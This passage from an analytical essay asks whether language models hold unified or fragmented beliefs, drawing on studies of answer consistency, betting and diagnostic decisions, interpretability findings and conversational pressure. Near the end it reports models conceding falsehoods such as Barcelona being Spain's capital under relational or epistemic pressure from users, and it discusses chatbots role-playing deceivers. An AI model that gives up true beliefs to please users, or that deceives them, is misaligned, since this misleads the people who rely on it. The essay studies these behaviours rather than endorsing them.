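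Qwen also gave too little probability to "the label is either Y or Z", which means the same as "the label is not X" but contains no negation, so the word "not" did not cause the error. Its violations were no smaller where it was confident, which suggests a general lean towards "no" on questions of this form rather than ignorance. Arcuschin and colleagues suspected the same lean in the Gemini case. The written probabilities erred in the opposite direction, so the method of reading an answer is part of the elicitation condition.

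Jev's errors look more like uncertainty, because they were largest on the texts where its answer was least certain. They were still about five times larger than the variation between identical requests, so chance alone does not explain them. Li, He and Li cite a comparison of GPT-5 with human judges in which the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

### The language of the question

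Changing the language of a question can change a model's answer on cultural matters. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) measures how often a model gives the same answer in different languages, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma trained to answer consistently across languages scored 0.387, 0.505 and 0.669 on multiple-choice questions, but only 0.076, 0.135 and 0.301 when they had to produce their own answers. The training had raised these scores by 13% to 31%, so the original models were even less consistent.

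Some of this may be because models interpret the question differently in different languages. If someone asks in Korean what people eat at New Year and doesn't name a country, a model may reasonably assume the question is about Korea. A different answer in Spanish would then also be correct. This does not explain different answers to a question such as when a bridge opened. Sokol and colleagues report that Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent on simple facts, across both translation and rewording.

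### Do answers switch in groups?

None of these studies shows groups of related answers switching together when the form of the question changes, and most could not have shown it. Faghih and colleagues wrote separate paraphrases for each question, so no wording was shared by many facts. Elazar and colleagues did use shared wordings, such as "premiered on" for every television series, but they counted agreement one fact at a time. In the work of Calderon and colleagues, the order of a question affects many facts at once, but each fact could have its own missing link, and they did not test whether losing one fact made the model more likely to lose a related one.

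Li, He and Li asked linked questions, and one of their results counts against dividing fragments by question form. If all questions of the form "Is the label X?" drew on one consistent fragment, Jev's probabilities for the three labels should add up to 1. On average they added up to 1.14, so its answers were inconsistent even within a single form. A fragmentationist could give each question its own row in the access table, but that would abandon the idea that beliefs come in batches.

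A better test, using the invented bridge, would be to take a model that says 1931 in some wordings and 1947 in others and also ask it, in each wording, whether the bridge opened before the Second World War and whether it was in use in 1940. If it consistently answers yes to both wherever it says 1931 and no to both wherever it says 1947, over many runs in separate conversations, the model would be retrieving one of two consistent sets of information depending on the wording.

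## Do models act and bet on what they say?

A model that gives two dates for the same bridge is only answering questions, but models also act on information, for example when they place a bet or recommend a test for a patient. Elga and Rayo's example of a cyclist who steers correctly but describes steering wrongly shows that information can guide what someone does without guiding what they say.

### Updating a probability

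A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can combine bets to make the agent lose for certain, as the dealer did with the ticket. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this theorem to language models. Coherence is a modest standard because, as *Revealed Rationality* points out, a model could meet it with terrible beliefs and goals.

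Coherence also requires updating beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of having diabetes, and then sees a test result that is three times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Her odds should triple from 0.3:0.7 to 0.9:0.7, which is a probability of 56%.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, update in this way. They showed each model part of a patient's medical record and asked it to say whether the patient was diabetic by answering T or F. They took its belief from the probabilities it gave the two letters, then revealed the rest of the record and asked again. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used these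 to calculate what its second answer should have been.

Pal and colleagues averaged the squared gap between the actual and calculated probabilities and got 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. A constant gap of 24 percentage points would give 0.06, and one of 50 points would give 0.25. Their summary reports an average difference of at most 30%, which may be lower than 50 points because squaring gives extra weight to large gaps.

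For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated probability predicted the real diagnosis better than the model's own second answer did. The calculation is therefore probably not to blame for the difference between them, even though it is hard to say how likely a set of measurements is. The second answer was even worse than the first, which used less information. So the models had useful information about what the measurements meant, but they used it only when Pal and colleagues asked about the measurements, not when they asked for the diagnosis. This looks like a difference between two rows of an access table. However, a model that must reply with a single letter has no room to work anything out.

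### Betting against a stated probability

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They then gave the models the market's probability and some capital, and asked them to bet.

The best bet depends on the price as well as the belief. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the price implies 75%, it should bet against the event, even though it thinks the event is likely. Pal and colleagues counted a bet as consistent if the model's stated probability favoured that side at that price. No model bet consistently more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet inconsistently more than half the time.

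The models also sized their bets poorly. Pal and colleagues told them to maximize either their expected money or the expected logarithm of their money, which rewards caution. Under the logarithmic goal, a model with a belief of 70% and a price of 50% should bet 40% of its capital. Most models ended up further from the best bet under this goal than if they had never bet.

Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they were not just unable to follow the instructions. They also chose the same side under both goals about 85–90% of the time. Random betting would match a model's beliefs about half the time, so a lower rate suggests that some other rule guided the bets. For example, a model that always backed the market's favourite while stating probabilities closer to 50% than the market's would nearly always bet on the wrong side by its own stated probabilities.

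This is weaker evidence of conflicting beliefs than it seems. The model saw the market price only when it had to bet, so its stated probability and its bet may reflect different evidence. A sensible forecaster who learns that the market disagrees may also change her mind. Pal and colleagues told the models to bet in line with their beliefs, but also told them the market was fair, which a model could take to mean that the price was accurate.

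### Finishing a sentence about a die

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of finding out what a model expects from a die. They asked a multiple-choice question about the probability of rolling a 2, and called the response the model's stated answer. They also gave the model a text saying that a fair die has been cast and "lands on face", and called the probabilities it gave to each number as the next word its revealed belief. They tested 12 open-weight models, among the best available in May 2024, in more than 500 settings.

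The larger models almost always chose 1/6 as the probability for a six-sided die, but most models favoured 1 when they completed a sentence about the result of a roll. For a single die, the largest error on any one face averaged between 0.06 and 0.17 in models without chat training. On a six-sided die, an error of 0.11 would mean, for example, giving a face a probability of about 28% instead of 17%. The completions also depended on an earlier roll, even when the prompt stated that the earlier roll made no difference.

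The completions were sometimes more accurate than the stated answers. Mondal and colleagues sometimes added a clue, such as that the result was even. In one case, a roll of a four-sided die was even and greater than 2, so it had to be 4. Ten of eleven models gave the wrong multiple-choice answer with a probability of at least 95%, while most of the completions put nearly all their probability on 4. If only the completions revealed what a model really believed, they should not be more accurate on only some questions.

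It is also doubtful that the completions reveal beliefs. A model that puts a high probability on "1" after "the die lands on face" is predicting how a text will continue, and writers do not choose numbers in their examples by rolling dice. People asked to pick a random number have favourites too, but this does not show that they think those numbers are more likely to come up. The version of the paper published in 2026, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, uses the more cautious terms "implicit" and "explicit" probabilistic reasoning. The dice experiments do show that a model can give the right probability and then fail to use it when writing a story, which matters to anyone using a model to simulate events.

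### Diagnosing patients

We usually can't say that an action conflicts with a belief without assuming what the agent wants. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a heart condition may reasonably treat it or not, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption by looking for patterns that would be irrational whatever the agent wanted. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children.

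Their main test is whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information about the patient's condition that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and some of them have it. If it diagnoses the sick patients more often than the healthy ones, it must be using information that the 30% doesn't reflect.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the size of the failure varied. Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision from the stated probability, and measured how much better it did if it also knew whether the patient had the condition. For GPT-5, they ran the test with minimal and with high reasoning:

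| Task | Improvement with minimal reasoning | Improvement with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Crying | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Fever | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% |

More reasoning brought GPT-5's decisions closer to its stated probabilities on every task. The result for the crying task is less clear, because the order reversed when the program could also see the patient's details.

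A second test checks whether a model is at least as likely to diagnose a condition when it gives that condition a higher probability. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed on every task. Llama 4 Scout failed badly on diabetes, where it got half of the comparisons between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out wrong.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether each model's probabilities were coherent with one another, regardless of its decisions. Suppose 40% of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 50% chance of a disease and non-smokers 20%. It should then give a patient whose smoking status is unknown a chance of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. Every model was typically much less coherent in this sense than a simple statistical program trained on the data, and the models whose decisions best matched their probabilities were no more coherent than the others. A model can therefore act on its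 stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with one another.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, treats any single answer as a noisy measurement of a belief. They therefore infer the belief from many answers and check whether it predicts the model's other answers.

The study used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and nine models each received 16 prompts per case in separate conversations. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number or on a scale. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these were different versions of the same choice.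 For example, a model should make the same decision whether it is told to screen anyone with at least a 33.3% chance of the disease, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

The statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief. Its stated probability varies around z. The probability that it says yes to decision j depends on z through

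log(P_j/(1 − P_j)) = α_j + β_j · log(z/(1 − z)),

where β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. The size of β_j determines how sharply the decision depends on z, and α_j and β_j together determine the threshold, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. With β = 3 and α = 2.08, the threshold is 1/3. The language model would then say yes 89% of the time when z is 0.5, and 11% of the time when z is 0.2.

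Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured success with the concordance index and R². The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain.

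For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. For the strongest models, predictions also remained accurate on ways of presenting the decision and kinds of case that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the statistical model. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

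### Do the findings conflict?

No model appears in more than one of the four studies, so differences between the results could come from the models, the tasks or the methods.

| Study | Strongest models | Test of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Do bets and updates match the ideal ones? |
| Mondal and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B | Do completions match the true probabilities? |
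| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 with high reasoning | Could any rational agent with these probabilities act this way? |
| *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* | GPT-5.6 Terra | Does one number predict the other answers? |

Capability probably explains part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder found a trend with capability within their own study, and GPT-5.6 Terra is far newer than any model Pal and colleagues tested. However, *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* reports that consistency did not improve with size alone, though it did improve with further training on code and mathematics. Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a task was a poor guide to whether it acted on its beliefs on that task.

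The tasks also differed in difficulty, since deciding whether to accept a bet with stated payoffs is much easier than choosing a side and a stake against a market price. Smolin and Wilder also let the models reason before each answer, whereas Pal and colleagues often inferred a belief from a single letter. How a belief is measured can even reverse a result. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and scored, from −1 to +1, whether they stuck more often to answers they were confident in. On the SimpleQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured its confidence from its word probabilities and +0.64 when they measured it from repeated answers.

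The studies also count different things as inconsistent. Suppose a model accepts bets only at better odds than its stated probability justifies. Pal and colleagues would count many of its bets as mistakes. Smolin and Wilder would estimate a higher threshold for bets and could then predict the model's bets well. They found this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

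So the findings mostly do not conflict. Older models, and models that answer without reasoning, often act in ways that their stated probabilities do not justify. For the strongest recent models, stated probabilities are a good guide to how they act in simple decisions. It is still unclear whether those models would also bet well on Metaculus questions.

### What one belief would mean for fragments

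If one number predicts all 16 answers about a patient, the 16 rows of the access table contain nearly the same credence, and the unified picture is enough. The inferred belief predicts answers that Smolin and Wilder did not use to infer it, so attributing it to the model does more than redescribe the model's behaviour.

They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers. If a model had one belief for reports and another for bets, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference for any of the nine models. This counts against fragmented belief even in the weak models, whose inconsistency looks more like noise than like two stable beliefs.

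However, these tasks were unlikely to reveal fragments. Each prompt contained the patient's whole profile or the transcript of the game, so a model never had to recall the details of a case from its weights. The reversal curse and Lucille's trouble with the name Gretl both arise when information has to be retrieved. Two fragments could also produce similar answers if both depended on the same evidence, such as a patient's age. And every task was a single yes-or-no decision, without the long series of steps in which a model might lose track of what it said earlier.

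The study did find that the inferred belief changed with the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case. Decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from ones that followed different reasoning. On this evidence, a model's belief about a case depends partly on the reasoning it has just produced, which can differ between two conversations that begin with the same question.

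## What happens inside a model when its answers conflict?

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's hidden belief from its answers alone. Researchers can also examine whether anything in the network itself corresponds to a fragment. One finding about Claude, Anthropic's model, seems to suggest that something does. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article reports comments by Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, who compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best on page 17. He thought it odd to ask what the book really thinks.

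Anthropic's published research supports a narrower claim than that the two mechanisms have no connection. If they had none, a model could encode a fact and still output a denial of it, and no internal process would detect the conflict.

### Bananas and sums

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the study that best matches this report's subject, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answered yes, and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered no. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the color of bananas and then compared it with the color in the question, which is how they had expected it to work.

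The researchers traced the answers to attention heads. A network processes text in layers, and the attention heads in each layer carry information from one word to another. Some, called concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, while others, called discordance heads, do so when they clash. The model therefore seems to detect that yellow suits a banana without first working out what colour a banana is.

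To test this, Kamath and colleagues altered the input to these heads, weakening the activation pattern for yellow and strengthening the one for red. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from Yes to No. The same heads helped check whether 18+5=23, where the model seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart without first adding 18 and 5. Kamath and colleagues call their account of the heads preliminary.

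The experiment shows that Haiku can check a claim without first retrieving the answer. It does not show that checking and recalling are unconnected, a description that comes from The Decoder rather than Anthropic. Haiku also did not contradict itself about bananas. But if a model has separate mechanisms for producing and checking an answer, one could fail where the other succeeds.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a failure of this kind in four small models. They gave each model short word problems with solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. All four models could complete the sums correctly every time. But when a solution contained the same wrong number twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", they usually missed the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the faulty solution and its error-free counterpart in only 12.4%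 of pairs.

The cause appears to be the order of processing. Attention heads in the middle layers check whether the two numbers in the solution match, but the correct sum can be read from the activations only in later layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones within a single pass, so the sum arrives too late for the check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1, the model's accuracy on these problems improved by around 81%.

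An access table for this model would have the correct sum on the row for completing an equation but not on the row for judging one, and the experiment explains why the rows differ. It does not reveal two fragments, though, because the model's verdicts did not come from a rival set of beliefs about arithmetic. The wrong numbers varied from problem to problem, and the model tended to accept whichever one the text repeated. The model is more like the machine that registers whether two numbers are odd or even but lacks the component that would compare them. A model that wrote out the sum before judging the solution would have it available in time.

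### One format, two readings

A network might also hold two conflicting items and select one when asked a question. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found a mechanism like this in a task where the prompt supplies both items. A text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. Capable models answer blue when asked what Anna thinks and red when asked about the cup itself. Steele and colleagues studied open models from three families, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and looked for where the network separates these two perspectives, which they call frames.

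They began with pairs of prompts that differed in colour. Using an automatic search, they found a small set of directions in the activations, which they call the value slot, that controlled the answer. When they copied only this part of the activations from a "red" prompt into a "blue" one, the model answered red. The slot found with questions about Anna's belief also worked on questions about reality, with 87–95% of its original effect. The network therefore represents believed and real colours in much the same format, and the slot does not determine whether a colour is believed or real.

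The choice between frames happens at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took activations from the same point in another prompt, about a different object in a different colour, and copied part of them into the question about the cup. Suppose the other prompt concerned somebody's belief about a green hat. The model would answer green if the copied part carried a colour, and blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, if it carried only the instruction to report a belief. The second result occurred in every test. Steele and colleagues call this component a router. There is one for belief and another for reality, and neither worked well in place of the other. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to zero.

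The beliefs in this experiment are Anna's, and Steele and colleagues take no position on what a model would need in order to have beliefs of its own. Both colours were in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall either from its weights. The experiment also used a small range of sentences, and one of the secondary controls failed on the Qwen models.

The study provides a working example of how one network can give contrary answers without separate stores. The invented model gives a bridge's opening date as 1931 under some wordings and 1947 under others. If it worked like the network in the study, it would have both dates in the same format, and the wording would determine which one it gave. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's isolation thesis, each date would instead belong to a separate structure.

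### When is an internal state a belief?

Even if researchers found both dates inside the model, they would still need to decide whether either was a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose a standard for this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They recommend looking inside the network because the usual ways of drawing out people's beliefs work badly on models. For example, a model cannot receive money promised for accurate forecasts and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter any activation in a model, which they cannot do with a person's brain.

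Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a level of confidence, and helps determine what the model outputs. They give four conditions for such a representation to count as belief-like. The last column of the table applies them to a model with two fragments that contradict each other.

| Condition | What it requires | How the fragmented model does |
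|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is generally right where we would expect the model to know the answer | Falls short on the disputed facts, because at least one fragment is wrong |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together, so that it does not mark both a claim and its negation as true | Fails across the fragments but can pass within each |
| Uniformity | It marks truth in the same way across different subjects | Passes if the fragments share a format and fails if each has its own |
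| Use | The model relies on it when producing outputs | Passes only in part, because each fragment guides some outputs and not others |

Contrary fragments always violate coherence, but whether they also violate uniformity depends on how the network is built. Two fragments could contradict each other in the same format, as the two colours of Anna's cup do. By contrast, small models that can add but cannot check a sum represent the correct sum accurately but don't use it when judging a solution.

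Herrmann and Levinstein treat the conditions as matters of degree, so a model that contradicts itself about a few bridges could still have largely belief-like representations. If a model met the conditions badly overall, they think describing it as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. A fragmentationist could apply the conditions separately to each way of asking a question. A model might then meet them well within each form of question but badly across forms, much as Lewis's beliefs were sensible on the street and on the train but inconsistent when combined.

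### Probes for truth

The usual tool for finding a representation of truth is a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate how it works with a simplified picture in which each claim is a dot, with true claims on one side and false claims on the other. The probe has to find the line between them.

A fragment theory gives a reason to ask whether a probe's dividing line between true and false statements stays in the same place across contexts. If a probe trained on statements about geography also worked on arithmetic, on questions, and late in a long conversation, this would be good evidence of a single representation of truth. If it failed, the model might represent truth differently in different contexts, as separate stores would suggest, or the probe might have learned something that merely correlated with truth in its training examples.

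In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that the probing techniques then used to detect belief had failed because they did not look for the right thing. Bertolazzi and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. The middle layers of the models they studied encode whether two numbers match. In most solutions that a probe would learn from, the matching numbers would also be correct, so a probe on those layers could seem to detect truth but still accept 5 + 8 = 16 if the solution also concludes that Jane has 16 apples. That failure would show that the probe was badly chosen, but not whether the model's beliefs are fragmented.

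Kamath and colleagues provide a little evidence that a signal for correctness can carry over between topics, since the same attention heads responded to claims about bananas and about sums. The evidence covers only these two kinds of claim, both in yes-or-no questions. They also found that Haiku used different features (recognizable patterns of activation) for correct answers and for false statements, and that each was active only in its own prompt. So truth and falsity may not always be opposite ends of one scale, although the simplified picture assumes they are.

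A probe that generalizes perfectly could still mislead. In one of the Qwen models, a probe could tell from the colour word alone whether it belonged to the clause about belief or the clause about reality, with no errors in layers 1 to 28. But the router, at the end of the question, selected the frame. The probe detected real information, but a researcher who relied on it would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place. The prompts in these three experiments were at most a few sentences long, so none of the experiments followed a signal through a long conversation.

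### A shared workspace

Separate stores would matter less if whatever a model retrieved became available to all its other processes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrow the idea of a workspace from a neuroscience theory, which holds that many specialized processes in the brain work largely in isolation, but a small selection of information enters a common workspace that many of them can use.

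Gurnee and colleagues calculated which direction in the activations made the model more likely to say each word or word piece in its vocabulary, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They could then read which concepts the model was ready to put into words, and replace one with another. When they gave it the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

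They also tested whether one change would affect many processes. After they replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. The method worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the method does not find the right directions for them.

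Information that many processes can read is not isolated, so these results count against strict separation for whatever enters the workspace. But not much enters it. About 25 of the directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Many tasks also ran without it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while it read the question:

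| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

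After the swap, the model says the passage is in French but continues it in Spanish, a pattern that held across eight passages. The model resembles Elga and Rayo's cyclist in this respect. Gurnee and colleagues created the conflict by intervening, so the result shows that a model's reports and performance can depend on different representations of the same fact, but it doesn't show that the two often disagree. They also don't claim that the processing outside the workspace consists of sealed-off modules, as one would expect if fragments were separate stores.

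Their other results suggest when a model is likely to combine its information. When they suppressed the ten most active directions at each point in the text, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell, to nearly zero in the strongest version of the test, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Recalling a banana's colour and checking a claim about it may both be simple enough to run outside the workspace, in which case the workspace would not reconcile them. Writing out the reasoning should help, because it puts intermediate results into the text, where later processing can use them. This fits the finding that reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions.

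Anthropic did this research on its own models, with some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report changed while they were discussing it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions.

### Two stores or one?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who define a database partly by the access it allows, did not know how to tell two stores from one store with limited access. That is fair for people, since psychologists mostly have to work from behaviour. In a network, researchers can separately change the contents and the mechanism that selects them. Steele and colleagues changed which colour the model reported by altering the value slot, and whose colour it reported by altering the router. The same directions controlled both believed and real colours, which should not have happened if the two were in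 stores with different formats.

On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's definition, a single store with a router could still count as fragmented if the router opened a whole batch of information at once. The example of Anna's cup cannot settle this, because each question concerned the colour of one object. A text in which Anna is wrong about several connected things would let researchers check whether the same router controlled all the answers. To study conflicts in a model's own answers, they could copy activations from the end of a wording that yields 1931 into one that yields 1947. If the model changed its date and also began to say that the bridge was in use in 1940, they would have found something inside the network that behaves like a change of fragment. If only the date changed, the wording would be selecting a single item.

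## Are the conflicting answers beliefs, or guesses, roles and concessions?

Suppose the invented model answers 1931 when someone asks when the bridge opened. In a new conversation, a prompt tells the model it is a tour guide. A visitor mentions that his grandfather attended the opening after the war, and asks what year the bridge opened. The model answers 1947. A fragmentationist could put the two answers in different rows of an access table and say the model has conflicting beliefs, but at least five other explanations would also account for them.

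The model may be uncertain, in which case both prompts should produce a similar mix of years over many runs. It may have taken the second question to be about a reopening after wartime damage, in which case the conflict should disappear once the prompt specifies the first opening. If it is playing a role, the date 1931 should still be available to it while it speaks as the guide. If it is giving way to the visitor, its answer should follow whatever date the visitor hints at. Or it may have no belief about the bridge and make up a date to suit the conversation.

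Repeating the prompts reveals uncertainty only if the program sometimes picks tokens other than the most probable one. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarize, point out that the user controls such settings, so both prompts must be run with the same settings.

### Giving way to the user

Sokol and colleagues tested how far models give way on facts that they plainly know. They looked for core beliefs, on which so much else depends that a person would normally keep them even without an answer to a clever objection. Their five candidates were that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2+2=4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure:

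| Kind of pressure | What the user argues |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | The model only repeats its training data and cannot check it |
| Relational | The model should trust the user, as a friend or partner would |
| Concession exploitation | The model has admitted some uncertainty, so it must apply the same doubt here |
| Meta-argumentative | The model's replies follow a predictable pattern of evasion |

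None of the arguments contained evidence about the claim itself. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only became less confident.

Relational pressure was enough to get concessions from all eight models tested in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, accepted that Barcelona was the capital after agreeing that friendship requires trust. Some of the eight models tested in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and rejected their premises. They conceded later, when the user argued that the models could not validate their own reasoning or described their habits of argument to them.

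Sokol and colleagues show that a model can give way in such conversations, but they don't report how often. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any run. They did not put human participants through the same arguments. They also describe the procedure inconsistently, once as stopping when the model gave way and once as continuing for all 20 turns, which makes it hard to compare how long different models held out.

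It is also doubtful that the models changed their beliefs. The prompts asked them to adopt the user's position sincerely and state it without caveats, and a model that was only following this instruction would give the same answers as one that had been persuaded. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world, but it began with "If the Earth is flat", which suggests that it was reasoning from a supposition. Sokol and colleagues excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but they accept that some of the rest may have been pretence. Asking a practical question later in the same conversation, such as what time it is in Tokyo when it is noon in New York, would help distinguish pretence from belief. A model that gave the usual answer and explained it by the Earth's rotation would probably have been humouring the user.

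Confidence provides another check. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that a model should not, on average, defer to the user more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. The study applies this standard to both stubborn and deferential models. If a model gives up its answers to sums as readily as its guesses, its concessions reveal little about what it believes. Some changes of mind are appropriate. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that should change a model's current beliefs from information that should not, and an appeal to friendship clearly belongs to the second kind.

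### Keeping to an answer

A model may also drift without any pressure, just because the conversation gets longer. Tomoki Tsujimura and colleagues examined this in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*. They were concerned that a model's text is a reliable record of its reasoning only if its beliefs change in step with the text.

Tsujimura and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option counted as correct, then assessed how well the model's later answers fitted its own choice. They avoided questions with known answers because these mix up consistency with ability. A model that is good at arithmetic may give the same sum at the start and end of a conversation because it can work it out twice, while a weaker model may change its answer through a slip. Neither result shows whether the model kept a belief. The design also let them separate inconsistency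 from reasoning failures and biases.

Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that superficial consistency and consistent beliefs may not be directly linked. This is a reason not to infer much about a model's beliefs from whether a single pair of answers matches.

When a model is free to choose its answer, conflicting answers can also show that it has no belief at all. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object for a person to guess. The chatbot answers yes or no, and when the person gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one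 at the start. Shanahan and colleagues add that a developer could easily fix this by letting the model write down its choice in hidden notes.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can keep to an unstated goal over many turns. They report that current models often lack stable internal representations that would anchor their replies in long conversations.

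Unlike a secret object, a fact about a real bridge may be in the training data. If it isn't, the model may be in the same position as the chatbot in the game. Its answers about the bridge will be consistent within one conversation, because its earlier answers are in the prompt. To test whether it has a belief, researchers therefore have to ask linked questions in separate conversations. If the model is uncertain but leans towards 1931, it should also lean towards saying that the bridge was in use in 1940. If it has no belief on the matter, there is no reason to expect the two answers to match.

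### Playing a part

Shanahan and colleagues used the game to support the view that chatbots play characters. The text a chatbot receives sets up a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text with what that character would plausibly say. If its training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, it may say that France are the champions, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have. On this view, the belief about France belongs to the character, and the model has no beliefs of its own.

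They also proposed behavioural tests for different kinds of false answer. A model that is making things up will give widely varying answers to the same prompt. One that plays an honest but misinformed character will give the same answer each time. One that plays a deceiver may also be consistent, but its answers will change with the listener. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An access table for the dealer would show stable but contrary answers under different conditions, much like the one for Elga and Rayo's witness, so the table alone cannot distinguish deception from fragmentation.

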